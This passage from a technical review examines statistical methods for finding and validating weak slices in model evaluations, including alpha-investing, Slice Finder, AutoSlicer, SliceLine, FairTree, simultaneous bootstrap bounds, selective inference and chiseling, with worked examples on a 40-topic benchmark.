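Another of the paper's policies gives each test the same small share of the budget. If the evaluator spreads a starting budget of 0.0475 over 50 tests, each runs at a level of about 0.00095, close to the Bonferroni cutoff for 50 tests. Each discovery adds to the budget and so allows more tests. When the budget runs out, the evaluator should in theory stop exploring. The paper leaves how to continue to future work, but mentions more data or a held-out set as possibilities.

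These policies are meant for people who explore data by drawing charts. The paper's system, AWARE, treats each chart as a test by default, lets the user correct that, and shows the remaining budget on a gauge. It therefore keeps a count of tests, which people searching by eye usually don't have.

### What the budget guarantees

Let R be the number of discoveries, V the number of false ones and α the reward for a discovery. The guarantee follows from how αR − V − W changes over a single test at level a.

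If the slice has no real gap, the test makes a false discovery with probability a. R and V then rise by 1 and W by α, so the quantity falls by 1. With probability 1 − a the test finds nothing, W falls by a/(1 − a), and the quantity rises by that amount. The average change is

−a + (1 − a) × a/(1 − a) = 0.

If the slice has a real gap, a discovery leaves the quantity unchanged and a failure raises it. The quantity therefore never falls on average. It starts at minus the initial budget W₀, and W never becomes negative, so

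E(V) ≤ αE(R) + W₀.

Chung and colleagues start with W₀ = α, which gives E(V) ≤ α(E(R) + 1). They state the guarantee as E(V)/E(R) ≤ α, without the added 1. This fails when the model has no weak slices, because every discovery is then false and the ratio is 1 for any procedure that ever reports a slice. With α = 0.05, the correct bound still limits the average number of false discoveries in that case to 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053.

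Foster and Stine point out that the ratio of averages is a weaker standard than the false discovery rate. Suppose that half of all evaluations report one slice, a false alarm, and the other half report 99 real ones. The evaluations average 0.5 false discoveries and 50 discoveries in total, a ratio of 1%. But the false discovery rate is 50%, because the only discovery in half of the evaluations is false. Statisticians later proved that rules of this kind also control the false discovery rate if the p-values of slices without a gap are independent of all the others.

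Slices in a lattice aren't independent. The proof above requires only that a slice with no gap has at most a chance a of passing, given the results of the earlier tests, but overlap between slices violates even this weaker condition. Suppose the model's extra errors on married people and on husbands were both accidents of sampling. After a false discovery for married people, the level for the next test would be 9%, but the slice of husbands would pass more than 80% of the time because the two slices contain mostly the same people. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* avoids the problem by assuming that all its tests are independent.

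### How the effect-size filter defeats the test

A more serious problem is that Slice Finder tests only slices whose measured gap has already passed the threshold T on the same data. Since t is roughly the effect size times √n, a slice of n items that passes this filter has a t of at least about T√n. With T = 0.4, this exceeds the cutoff for the first test once the slice has about 20 items, so any larger slice that reaches the test is bound to pass it. The budget grows with each discovery and never runs out, and by the tenth test a p-value of 0.33 would count as significant.

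Suppose the model is equally good on all 40 topics, with 100 questions each, and the evaluator sets T at 0.2. That corresponds to a gap of 8 points, or two standard errors.

- Each topic has a 2.3% chance of passing the filter by luck.
- The chance that at least one of the 40 does so is 1 − 0.977⁴⁰, or about 60%.
- Every topic that passes has a p-value of 0.023 or less, so the test at the 4.8% level confirms it.

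Slice Finder would report a false weakness in about 60% of evaluations (55% when counting correct answers as whole numbers instead of using the normal curve). It would report an average of 0.9 false weaknesses per evaluation, while the guarantee allows 0.053. In the proof, a slice with no gap passes with probability a, but here it passes with probability 1.

Researchers who study gene activity have the same problem when they keep only genes whose activity differs between two groups by at least a set ratio. *Filtering, FDR and power* (van Iterson, Boer and Menezes, 2010) shows that a filter biases the correction for multiple tests unless it removes genes with no real difference evenly across the range of p-values. Such an effect-size threshold removes the large p-values and keeps the small ones.

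Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem in this example, because the sorting step also uses the scores. All 40 topics have 100 questions, so they are sorted by effect size and the topic that did worst is always tested first. Without any filter, that topic would pass at the 4.8% level about 86% of the time. The sorting problem matters less when slices differ in size, since size doesn't depend on the scores.

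Chung and colleagues also gave Slice Finder a slider that changes T and updates the list, because users may not know what threshold to set. A user who moves the slider until the list looks interesting is searching again, and the budget doesn't account for that search.

### Moving the tests to a held-out half

The evaluator can keep the whole search and fix the tests by running them on data the search didn't use. In the example, the filter would use the 50 discovery questions on each topic. An 8-point gap is now only 1.4 standard errors, so about three of the 40 equally good topics pass the filter by chance. The evaluator lists these topics in order and tests them on the held-out half, where their earlier bad luck has no effect. The first test makes a false discovery 4.8% of the time. Otherwise best-foot-forward stops, because it has used its whole error allowance on that test. The overall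 chance of a false alarm drops from about 60% to just under 5%.

After the split, the evaluator knows how many tests there will be, so Holm's procedure works too. Alpha-investing is still useful if the evaluator may add more slices later.

*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* argues against using held-out data, but it criticizes a different procedure from honest estimation, one that tests every hypothesis on both halves of the data at the 5% level and accepts those that pass twice. With 25 independent hypotheses and no real effects, the chance of a false discovery is 1 − (1 − 0.0025)²⁵, or 6%, so the paper concludes that splitting the data doesn't solve the problem. In its example, requiring significance twice also cuts power from 99% on the full data to 76%. Honest estimation requires significance only on the held-out half, where the power in the same example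 is 87%, and corrects for the number of slices tested there. The paper is right that testing on all the data is more powerful when the list of hypotheses is fixed.

### Slice Finder's own experiment

Chung and colleagues compared alpha-investing with the Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg procedures on the census data, at significance levels up to 1%. They report that alpha-investing and Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the weak slices than Bonferroni did, at the price of more false discoveries, and that alpha-investing identified slices slightly more accurately than either. (A later sentence says that Bonferroni had a high false discovery rate, which doesn't fit.)

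These comparisons are hard to interpret because calculating a false discovery rate requires knowing which slices are truly weak, and Chung and colleagues say they don't know this for real datasets. In an earlier experiment, they flipped half the labels in randomly chosen slices and counted only those slices as weak, so finding a real weakness in the original data counted as a mistake. They don't explain which slices they counted as weak in the false-discovery experiment.

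The experiment also has no condition in which the model is equally good everywhere, which would have shown directly how often the filter and the test together produce a false alarm. The results therefore provide some evidence about which correction finds more slices, but they don't establish that Slice Finder keeps false discoveries at the stated level.

### Thousands of tests at a fixed level

AutoSlicer, a system developed at Google, handles larger datasets and also works with measures such as AUC. It estimates the uncertainty of each gap with a bootstrap of 20 resamples, then flags slices with a p-value below a fixed 0.01 (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022, *AutoSlicer*). Liu and colleagues describe no correction for the number of slices.

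On a dataset about electricity prices, AutoSlicer examined 30,000 candidates and reported 317 slices on which the model did significantly worse than average. If the model had no weak slices, valid tests at the 1% level would still flag about 300 of the 30,000, or about 150 if the p-values are two-sided and only weaknesses count. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 317, which excludes slices that lie inside other flagged slices. Many of the flagged slices may be real weaknesses, but a user can't tell which ones from the p-values.

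AutoSlicer's fastest search strategy probably adds to the problem. It first divides the slices that narrowly missed significance, because narrower slices inside them are more likely to pass. Some of these pass because they share data with a larger slice that did badly by chance. Suppose a slice has no real gap but happens to have a one-sided p-value of 0.02. A random half of it then has an 11% chance of a p-value below 0.01, instead of 1%. If the system can halve the slice by any of ten unrelated features, the chance that at least one half has a p-value below 0.01 is about 91%.

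### Ranking slices without a test

SliceLine does without significance tests. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, give every slice a score that balances its error against its size,

score = w × (slice error / overall error − 1) − (1 − w) × (n / n_S − 1),

where n is the number of items in the data, n_S the number in the slice and w a weight between 0 and 1. The method finds the slices with the highest scores, provided that the scores are above zero and the slices reach a minimum size. Slice Finder's search can miss the worst slices because it stops early and doesn't look inside slices it has reported. SliceLine avoids this by ruling out large parts of the lattice mathematically, so it can guarantee that the slices it returns are the highest-scoring ones.

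Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely because users usually set a large minimum size, ask for only a few slices and inspect them by hand. The minimum in their paper is 32 items or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. The documentation for the Python version, SliceLine's *Slicefinder*, sets the default at 10 items and wrongly says that the minimum "ensures statistical significance". With 10 items and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 13 percentage points, and asking for only the few worst slices favors those that scored low by chance.

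The score can also be negative for small slices with serious weaknesses. A slice with half of the items needs an error rate more than 67% above average to get a positive score with the Python default of w = 0.6, and more than 11% above average with w = 0.9. Contract law has 100 of the 4,000 questions, so n/n_S − 1 = 39. Even with w = 0.9, its error rate would have to be more than 5.3 times the average. Because the average is 20%, SliceLine would give contract law a negative score even if the model got all 100 questions wrong.

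### One test for every cut point

Numerical features are especially hard for these tools. Dividing age into ranges can hide a weakness that begins in the middle of a range, and trying every cut point multiplies the number of tests. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) addresses this with a method from psychometrics that researchers use to check whether exam questions are harder for some groups than for others of equal ability.

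The evaluator sorts the n items by the feature, for example from the youngest person to the oldest. Each item has a residual r, the model's prediction minus the true value. The test then follows the running sum

W(i) = [1/(s√n)] × sum of (r − mean r) over the first i items,

where s is the standard deviation of the residuals. The sum begins and ends at zero. If the model's errors have nothing to do with age, the sum wanders randomly in between. If the model overestimates for the young and underestimates for the old, the sum climbs steadily and then comes back down. The test statistic is the greatest distance from zero, which exceeds 1.358 by chance in 5% of large samples. Debelak calls this the fluctuation test. It covers every cut point at once, so no further correction for cut points is necessary.

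The same calculation works with right-or-wrong scores in place of residuals. Suppose an evaluator sorts 1,000 questions from shortest to longest, and the model answers 84% of the shorter half and 76% of the longer half correctly. Halfway through, the deviations from the 80% average sum to 500 × 0.04 = 20. Dividing by s√n = 0.4 × 31.6 gives 1.58, which is significant.

Testing all the cut points together reduces power somewhat. To be significant, the gap at a cut in the middle has to be at least 2.7 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a two-sided test of a cut named in advance. At a cut that separates a tenth of the items from the rest, the gap has to be at least 4.5 standard errors.

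For a feature with several unordered categories, such as topic, FairTree ranks the categories by mean residual on a random half of the data and runs the test on the other half. This builds honest estimation into the tool. The method detects broad differences better than a single weak category. With 40 topics and 50 held-out questions on each, one topic would have to be about 50 points below the average for its shortfall alone to push the sum past 1.358.

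FairTree runs a second test on the squared residuals, which can show that predictions are less consistent in some group even if they are right on average. It applies a Bonferroni correction across features, splits the data at the most extreme point of the most significant feature, and repeats this in each part. The p-value for the first split accounts for the choice of cut point, but the measured gap at that cut doesn't, so an evaluator still needs held-out data to measure the gap.

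### FairTree's simulations

Debelak compared FairTree with SliceLine on simulated essay grades, but found no current software for Slice Finder. Each dataset had five features with two values each, and at most one was related to the grading errors. SliceLine ran with a weight of either 0.6, its default, or 0.9, which Debelak chose to make it as sensitive as possible. Debelak also tested a version of FairTree that randomly shuffles group membership to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. The table shows how often each method flagged any feature in 1,000 datasets.

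| Items | False alarms, fluctuation | False alarms, shuffling | False alarms, SliceLine at 0.9 | Real gap found, fluctuation | Real gap found, shuffling | Real gap found, SliceLine at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 4.4% | 94% | 41% | 7% | 95% |
| 200 | 2.7% | 5.4% | 76% | 89% | 15% | 85% |
| 500 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 26% | 100% | 35% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 4.6% | 3.2% | 3% | 100% | 73% | 66% |

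The real gap in these columns is 0.3 grade points between two groups of equal size. With 100 items, SliceLine flagged something 95% of the time, but this is very weak evidence of a gap because it flagged something almost as often when there was none.

SliceLine's false alarms fell with sample size because sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, while the tool's threshold stays fixed. At a weight of 0.9, a slice containing half the data passes the threshold if its average loss is more than 11% above the overall average. With 100 items, chance typically moves a half's average by about 15%, and the search has ten halves to choose from. With 1,000 items, chance moves the average by about 5%. The low false-alarm rate at 1,000 items is therefore specific to these datasets, and a user who searched more features or smaller slices could get many more false alarms.

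With its default weight, SliceLine found no slices in any dataset, including those with real gaps. For a slice containing half of the data, its threshold is an average loss 67% above the overall average. The largest gap in the simulation, 0.4 points, raised the affected group's average loss only about 20% above the overall average.

The fluctuation test had more power partly because it used signed errors, which clearly show a shift in one direction like the one the simulated weakness caused in the grades. The other methods used squared errors, in which such a shift is much fainter. An evaluator whose scores are only right or wrong has no signed errors and shouldn't expect the same advantage. Power also depended on the affected group's size. With 500 items and a gap of 0.25 points, the fluctuation test found a weakness in a group of 100 about 91% of the time, but in a group of 50 only 32%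 of the time.

The false-alarm rates don't test how FairTree handles cut points, because a feature with two values has only one possible cut. Another simulation included a numerical feature, age from 13 to 18, with a gap that began at 15. The fluctuation test found the gap in all 200 datasets, the shuffling version in 10% and SliceLine in 7%. But this simulation had no matching datasets without a gap, so it couldn't measure false alarms. The claim that one test covers all cut points without extra false alarms therefore rests mainly on the mathematics, which is well established for large samples.

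Debelak also tried FairTree on census data after adding an error to the predictions for everyone under 25. When ages were grouped into ten-year bands, FairTree placed the break at 35, because one band included both affected and unaffected people.

A test can detect a real difference without identifying its cause. In one simulation, the grading was biased on one essay topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The fluctuation test detected a difference in every dataset but identified the topic as the source in only 66% of them.

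## Valid inference without splitting the data

FairTree's fluctuation test needs no split because its cutoff comes from the distribution of the largest deviation over all cut points, so it accounts for the search. The same reasoning extends to any well-defined collection of slices, and to confidence bounds as well as tests. Other methods condition on the result of the search, correct the estimate afterwards, or hold out only the scores that the final test needs. All these methods use the data more efficiently than a single split, but each suits only certain kinds of search.

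### Bounds that hold for every slice at once

Suppose an evaluator knew how far the luckiest slice in a sample tends to score above its true mean. Subtracting that amount from every slice's score would give lower bounds that all hold together. Anyone could then pick a slice after seeing the scores, for any reason, and still rely on its bound. Cherian and Candès estimate the amount with a bootstrap:

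1. Measure each slice's mean score and its share p of the items.
2. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the items, with replacement, and measure every slice again.
3. For each slice, multiply the change in its mean by its share in the original data and by its share in the resample. Record the largest result over all slices.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (500 in their experiments) and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values, t*.
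5. The lower bound for each slice is its measured mean minus t*/p².

Upper bounds, which can show a weakness, work the same way with the signs reversed. If the reference is an estimated average instead of a fixed target, the evaluator re-estimates it in each resample.

Without the multiplication by weights in step 3, the maximum would depend almost entirely on tiny slices, because the mean of a slice with three items can jump by tens of points between resamples. But the weights also make the bounds far too loose for small slices. A topic with 100 of the 4,000 questions has a tenth the share of a law section with 1,000, so its correction is 100 times as large, although its standard error is only about three times as large.

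Cherian and Candès therefore divide each result in step 3 by

s = max(p, p*)^(3/2) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of all the scores and p* is a minimum share, 1% in their experiments. The bound becomes the mean minus t* × s/p². For slices above the minimum share, the correction is now proportional to σ/√p, as in an ordinary confidence interval. Below it, the correction still grows with 1/p², so a slice with a quarter of the minimum share has a correction 16 times as large as a slice at the minimum. The formula can also use each slice's own standard deviation, but Cherian and Candès advise against this in most cases because estimating it can make the bounds less reliable in small samples.

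With 40 equally large topics, the correction is about 3.0 standard errors, or 12 points. Contract law has the lowest score, 70%, so the evaluator could state with 95% confidence that the model's accuracy is at least 58% on every topic. A Bonferroni correction would give practically the same answer, because the topics don't overlap. When slices overlap, the bootstrap gives a smaller correction than Bonferroni, because the largest error is less extreme. In one demonstration, Cherian and Candès checked prediction intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. They computed bounds for 1,275 overlapping ranges of a feature that ran from 0 to 5. With 4,000 items, they could say with 95% confidence that the intervals contain the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length 1 and at least 83.0% of the time in every range of length 2.

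The collection of slices can even be infinite, but it can't be too rich. If it included every possible set of questions, one slice would contain exactly the questions the model got wrong, and no correction could make its score informative. The theorem requires the collection to have a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points from which the slices can pick out every subset. Ranges of one feature have a dimension of 2. They can pick out both of any two points, either one alone, or neither, but they can't pick out the outer two of three points without the middle one. Rectangles defined by ranges of several features also have a finite dimension, as does any finite list of slices.

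The guarantee applies to large samples. Cherian and Candès tested it on simulated data in which a model's errors grew with a feature. They put simultaneous 90% bounds on the mean squared error in different ranges of that feature. Power in the table is the share of ranges with a true error below 0.5 for which the bounds ruled out 0.5.

| Items | Coverage, unscaled | Coverage, rescaled | Power, unscaled | Power, rescaled |
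|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 84% | 4% | 15% |
| 200 | 83% | 81% | 8% | 27% |
| 400 | 86% | 84.5% | 15% | 43% |
| 800 | 89.5% | 88.5% | 26% | 61% |
| 1,600 | 90.5% | 88% | 38% | 74% |

Rescaling at least doubled the power at most sample sizes and reduced coverage only slightly. Each coverage figure comes from 200 trials and has a standard error of about 2 points, so 88% at 1,600 items is consistent with the nominal 90%. Coverage at 100 to 400 items is below 90% by more than chance would explain. With a few hundred items, it is reasonable to treat a nominal 90% bound as closer to 80–85%.

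A simpler version of the method gives only a yes-or-no certificate that a slice meets a tolerance. It weights each slice by its share once instead of twice, which lets a computer search infinitely many ranges efficiently. The nominal rate of false certificates was 10%. In a simulation where the true error was almost exactly at the tolerance everywhere, the actual rate was 14.5% of trials with 100 items, 17% with 400 and 9.5% with 1,600.

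Cherian and Candès also applied the bounds to COMPAS. Among defendants whom the score classed as high risk, they found with 90% confidence that the reoffense rate was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for African-American defendants than for Caucasian defendants. This bound is slightly lower than Tang and colleagues' 2.5 points for a similar comparison, and it allows for the uncertainty in both groups' rates.

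### P-values that allow for the split

Selective inference compares the result only with samples in which the search would have picked the same slice. For example, the two-group algorithm described earlier reports groups L and R separately only if L scores more than 5 points higher. With 100 questions in each group, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points. Suppose the measured difference is 12 points. If the groups are equal, 1.7% of all samples have a difference at least this large, but the algorithm splits the groups in only 18.8% of samples. Among those, the share with a difference of 12 points or more is 0.017/0.188 = 9%, so the selective p-value is 0.09 instead of 0.017. To reach the 5% level, the difference has to be at least 13.3 points instead of 9.3.

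*Tree-Values* (Neufeld, Gao and Witten, 2022) extends this calculation to CART, where the condition for a split is much more complicated than a single threshold. The method hypothetically varies the difference between the means of two groups from the same split, leaving everything else in the data unchanged. For each difference, it determines whether CART would still have produced these two groups after growing and pruning the tree. Each comparison with a rival split is a quadratic inequality in the difference, so the method can find every difference that meets this condition by solving inequalities instead of refitting the tree.

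In one illustration with 100 observations, the measured difference between two groups was −14.9. CART would have produced the same two groups for any difference from −19.8 to −1.8 or from 0.9 to 34.9. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least 14.9 in size under a normal curve centered on zero and restricted to those two ranges.

A confidence interval for the mean of a single leaf takes more work, because CART could have reached the same leaf by making its splits in another order. Five splits can be made in 120 orders. Neufeld and colleagues recommend conditioning on the order CART used, which loses very little power in their simulations.

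They compared the method with splitting the data in half, using simulated datasets of 200 observations and 10 features in which the true means followed a three-level tree. They counted a true split as detected if some split in the fitted tree divided the observations in nearly the same way, and checked whether that split's p-value was below 0.05. Trees grown on all the data detected more of the true splits than trees grown on half, so the selective test also rejected more of the false null hypotheses. In 5,000 datasets with no real differences, both methods produced valid p-values.

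The table shows how often 95% intervals for the difference between two sibling groups contained the true value.

| Level of the tree | Selective | Ordinary, same data | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 83% | 92% |
| 2 | 95% | 41% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 55% | 92% |

The split intervals have too little coverage here because Neufeld and colleagues define the true value as the average over all 200 observations, at their particular feature values, while the held-out half measures only its own observations. The intervals do have the right coverage for the held-out observations.

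Selective inference can produce very wide intervals. In the two-group example, a measured difference of 12 points gives a selective 95% interval from −7 to 23, compared with 1 to 23 for the ordinary interval. If the measured difference is 6 points, just past the threshold, the selective interval runs from −112 to 14, even though a gap in accuracy can't exceed 100 points. Among results that pass the threshold, one this close to it could come from almost any true difference. Trees have the same problem when a small change in the data would have led to different splits, and the widest intervals in the simulations came from such trees.

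The method also needs strong assumptions. Neufeld and colleagues derive it for normally distributed scores with the same known variance and a pruning penalty fixed in advance. Right-or-wrong scores are not normal, and their variance depends on the accuracy the evaluator is trying to estimate. Averages over large groups are nearly normal, but the selective p-value is often a ratio of two small tail probabilities, where the normal approximation is least accurate. If the evaluator chooses the penalty by cross-validation on the same data, the calculation doesn't account for that choice.

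### An interval for the worst slice

An evaluator who reports only the lowest-scoring topic doesn't need bounds on the other 39. The zoom correction by Zrnic and Fithian exploits this by ignoring slices that had no realistic chance of coming last. Their simplest version finds the upper end of the interval for the worst of m slices in four steps:

1. Start with all m slices and the full error allowance α.
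2. Calculate the Bonferroni half-width r, which uses an error rate of α divided by the number of slices still included.
3. Look at the best-scoring slice still included. If its score is within 4r of the worst slice's score, stop and use r.
4. Otherwise drop that slice, reduce α by the probability of a sampling error larger than (distance − r)/3, and return to step 2.

For the lower end, the limit in step 3 is 2r, and step 4 uses one third of the sum of the distance and the uncorrected half-width. The upper end gets more protection because the worst slice's measured score is probably too low. The method works for any dependence between the slices, so they can overlap.

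In the 40-topic example, the gap for contract law on all 4,000 questions is −10.3 points with a standard error of 4.6. The Bonferroni half-width for 40 topics is 3.23 standard errors, or 14.9 points. For the upper end, the procedure drops a topic only if it scores about 60 points higher than contract law, which is impossible because it would require an accuracy of 130%. For the lower end, the topic must score about 30 points higher, which would require a perfect score. Unless some topic has a perfect score, both calculations stop at the first topic, and the zoom interval is the same as the Bonferroni interval.

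| Method | Measured gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval on all the data, ignoring the search | −10.3 | −19 to −1 |
| Zoom correction on all the data | −10.3 | −25 to +5 |
| Held-out half only | −6.3 | −19 to +6 |

The held-out interval is slightly narrower than the Bonferroni interval, even though it uses half as many questions, and its center is free of selection bias. The difference in width doesn't depend on the particular scores. Halving the data multiplies the standard error by √2, so the held-out interval extends 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 full-data standard errors each way, compared with 3.23 for Bonferroni with 40 slices. The Bonferroni interval is narrower only if the list has eight slices or fewer. However, an evaluator who uses all the data is more likely to pick the topic that is truly weakest, and gets valid intervals for all 40 topics. The held-out intervals are also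 no longer narrower if the evaluator tests three or more slices on the held-out half and corrects for them.

The zoom correction helps when many slices score far above the lowest one. If the other 39 topics all scored 10 points higher than contract law, the procedure would start to drop them at around 900 questions per topic for the lower end of the interval and 3,600 for the upper end. With 2,500 questions per topic, the lower end would need almost no correction. Large leaderboards can reach that precision. Zrnic and Fithian applied the method to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The method can also list the candidates that might truly be the best. It left six models on that list when strength was measured by share of votes won, compared with nine for a Bonferroni correction, and one instead of two when strength was measured by the Bradley–Terry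 score.

The same calculation can list which of the 40 topics might truly be the weakest. The list includes every topic within 2r (about 30 points) of the lowest score. That would probably be all 40, so this method does not support the claim that contract law is the model's weakest topic.

A conditional interval for the worst slice works like the selective intervals for trees. Given that contract law came last, its score must be below the next-worst topic's, so the evaluator uses a normal distribution cut off at that topic's score. If the next-worst topic scored 80%, the upper end of the 95% interval for contract law's accuracy would be 80.4%, slightly above the ordinary interval's 79.0%. If the next-worst topic scored 71%, the upper end would be about 148%, which is uninformative because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Zrnic and Fithian cite a proof that such intervals have infinite length on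 average.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's hybrid method limits the width of the conditional interval by keeping it inside a simultaneous one. When scores are normal with known covariances, Zrnic and Fithian consider the hybrid method the most powerful option in most cases. They expect that using the zoom interval as the outer limit would improve it further.

### Correcting the estimate itself

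Widening the interval does not correct the exaggerated estimate. An evaluator may want to estimate the true score of the topic that measured lowest or the true score of the topic that is actually weakest, and Berman and colleagues show that these two natural targets conflict. In the earlier example where true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest measured score averages 69.2%, while true accuracy averages 76.1% for that topic and 73.5% for the weakest one. The measured score is 6.9 points too low for the chosen topic but only 4.3 points too low for the weakest one. The difference of 2.6 points is the regret, which is how far the chosen topic's true accuracy exceeds the weakest topic's on average. A correction that is right for one target will be wrong for the other unless the regret is zero.

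In their simulations with two treatments, no method won everywhere.

| True difference, in standard deviations | Least bias for the chosen option | Least bias for the truly best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap correction |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction |

These results come from experiments with 20 to 100 people in total. The bias depends on the difference relative to its standard error, so the boundaries between the rows would move in larger samples. For right-or-wrong scores at 80% accuracy, 0.8 standard deviations is 32 percentage points, and few slices will have a gap that large.

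When two options are tied, the ordinary bootstrap also fails to reproduce the sampling distribution of the larger sample mean, however much data there is. The standard fixes require choosing a setting, such as the size of each resample, and Berman and colleagues found that the results changed substantially with that choice. Bootstrap corrections also increase the variance of the estimate, so a less biased estimate can have a larger average error. Empirical Bayes shrinkage avoids resampling, but it can hide one unusually weak subgroup. For confidence intervals, Berman and colleagues propose a form of empirical likelihood that first tests whether the options are tied and uses the result to set its cutoff. Throughout their simulations, these intervals contained the mean of the truly best option at close to the stated rate.

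León and Anderson developed a resampling correction for subgroups found in clinical trials. For the 40 topics, the basic idea works like this:

1. Resample the questions and measure every topic again.
2. Find the topic that comes last in the resample, and record how far its new score is below its original one.
3. Average this shortfall over many resamples, and add it to the measured score of the topic that came last in the real data.

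The average shortfall estimates how much the search exaggerates the effect. In a trial, each resample would normally require refitting a statistical model for every candidate subgroup. León and Anderson instead calculate each patient's influence on each subgroup's effect once, then apply random weights to the patients. Every subgroup gets the same weights, so the estimates for overlapping subgroups tend to rise and fall together. On data from a breast cancer trial, this took less than half a second, while rerunning the whole search took 72 seconds to 10 minutes.

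The correction doesn't remove all of the bias. Chance has already spread the topics' scores apart in the real data, so fewer topics are likely to score lowest in the resamples than in new samples from equal topics. If all 40 topics have a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest score is 8.6 points too low on average, and the correction adds back only 6.1 points, which brings the average to 77.5%. If the true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the correction raises the average lowest score from 69.2% to 74.6%, but the true accuracy of the lowest-scoring topic averages 76.1%. León and Anderson prove that the remaining bias is of the same order as the standard error and can change sign when one subgroup is well ahead of the others.

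In their simulated trials with a true hazard ratio of 1, the three search methods overstated the ratio by 57% to 63% before the correction. After the correction, the average errors were −7%, +7% and −10%. The 95% intervals contained the true effect in the reported subgroup 98% or 99% of the time. In the harder design, where the treatment helped the subgroup, the correction cut one method's overstatement from 111% to about 18%.

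The theory requires a candidate list that doesn't depend on the outcomes, and a search that ranks candidates by the same number the evaluator will report. Two of the three search methods propose candidates with a fitted model, so each full rerun of the search would produce a different list. On the breast cancer data, the corrected hazard ratio for one subgroup found this way was 1.11 with the fast method and 0.89 with full reruns, which are on opposite sides of 1, the value for no effect.

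The correction also doesn't reduce false discoveries. In the simulations with a true hazard ratio of 1, the three methods falsely identified a harmful subgroup in 66%, 70% and 98% of trials. León and Anderson recommend estimating this rate by simulation and reporting it separately from the corrected effect.

### Revealing the scores a few at a time

Cheng, Spector and Janson (2025), in *Chiseling*, start with the whole population and cut it down to a subgroup, using only data that they have already cut away. Suppose an evaluator wants to find a slice on which the model is wrong more than 25% of the time. The procedure would be:

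1. Reveal the scores of a random part of the questions, such as 20%, and set these questions aside. The region under consideration includes every remaining question.
2. Use the revealed scores to fit any model that predicts errors from the questions' features.
3. Cut off the part of the region with the lowest predicted error rate until one more question falls outside. Reveal its score and refit the model.
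4. Once the predicted error rate exceeds 25% throughout the region, test whether the error rate on the questions inside is higher than 25%.
5. If the test finds nothing, continue cutting and test again. Stop at the first significant result.

The test in step 4 is valid because the scores inside the region did not influence its boundary. They are still a random sample from the region, however complicated its shape. An ordinary split is a special case in which the evaluator never refits the model after step 2. Refitting lets the search use the scores of held-out items outside the chosen slice, which an ordinary split would leave unused.

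Repeated tests need an error budget. If the tests run at levels a₁, a₂ and so on, the overall error rate stays within α as long as

1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)… ≤ α.

Later tests also account for earlier tests that did not reject the null hypothesis. Suppose a region of 100 questions is tested against an error rate of 20% at the 2.5% level. Rejection requires at least 29 wrong answers, and the region has fewer. If the next ten questions to leave the region include one wrong answer, the remaining 90 can contain at most 27. A high count is now less likely under the null hypothesis than it would be in a fresh sample, so the cutoff for the second test can be lower. For right-or-wrong scores, this calculation uses exact binomial probabilities and is valid for samples of any size.

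Cheng and colleagues score a subgroup by multiplying its share of the population by the amount its mean exceeds the cutoff. In simulations with right-or-wrong outcomes, 100 features and a cutoff of 90%, the best version of chiseling scored 40% to 150% higher than the next-best method. The competing methods were an ordinary data split and a split that tested several nested regions. In simulated randomized trials the advantage was 20% to 59%, and it was 13% to 40% when the prediction model had the wrong form.

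They also reanalyzed a survey experiment with 36,501 responses. Asking about "assistance to the poor" instead of "welfare" raises support for government spending by about 35 percentage points overall. With a cutoff of 45 points, chiseling found a subgroup of about 4% of respondents, with a measured effect of 50 points.

That figure of 50 points is probably too high, because the procedure stops at the first region that passes its test, and a region whose estimate is high by chance passes sooner. The guarantee covers only the claim that the effect exceeds 45 points. Cheng and colleagues describe chiseling as a method for rejecting one region at a fixed cutoff, and say that point estimates and tight intervals need more work. The search also can't restore any part of the region it has removed.

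Chiseling depends on features that make it possible to predict the hidden scores from the revealed ones. If errors rise steadily with question length, an analyst can use the scores on short questions to decide where to cut next. With 40 unrelated topics, scores in chemistry and history are little help in predicting scores in contract law, so nearly all the information has to come from the initial random part, and the method would have little advantage over splitting the data.

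A person can choose what to cut from the region by following hunches and reading wrong answers, as long as they see only the scores outside the region. A program or a colleague has to keep the remaining scores hidden. Chiseling can't make the inference valid if the person choosing the cuts has already browsed all the results.

### Matching the method to the search

The right method depends mainly on how the evaluator finds the slice.

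| How the evaluator finds the slice | Suitable method | What it requires | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a list fixed in advance, reporting any number of slices | Bootstrap bounds for all slices at once | Several hundred items or more, and no very small slices | With 40 separate topics, intervals about 65% wider than ordinary ones, centered on uncorrected scores |
| With a decision tree | Tree-values for roughly normal scores; otherwise a held-out half | Known variance and a pruning penalty fixed in advance | Very wide intervals if the tree is unstable |
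| As the single worst slice on a list | A held-out half or new questions for nine or more slices; the zoom correction for eight or fewer | A clean split, or a complete list | A greater chance of picking the wrong slice after a split; a biased center without one |
| By an unrecorded human search | A held-out half or new questions; chiseling if the search hasn't started | Scores that the person has not seen | Fewer items for the final test; with chiseling, no unbiased estimate of the gap |

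## Judging a reported weak slice

A reader of a report that a model fails on a slice usually can't repeat the search that found it, and must rely on the methods section to learn what the evaluators searched, on which data, how many slices the search covered, which test and correction they used, and whether they measured the gap again on unseen items. Four published methods for finding weak slices differ widely on these points.

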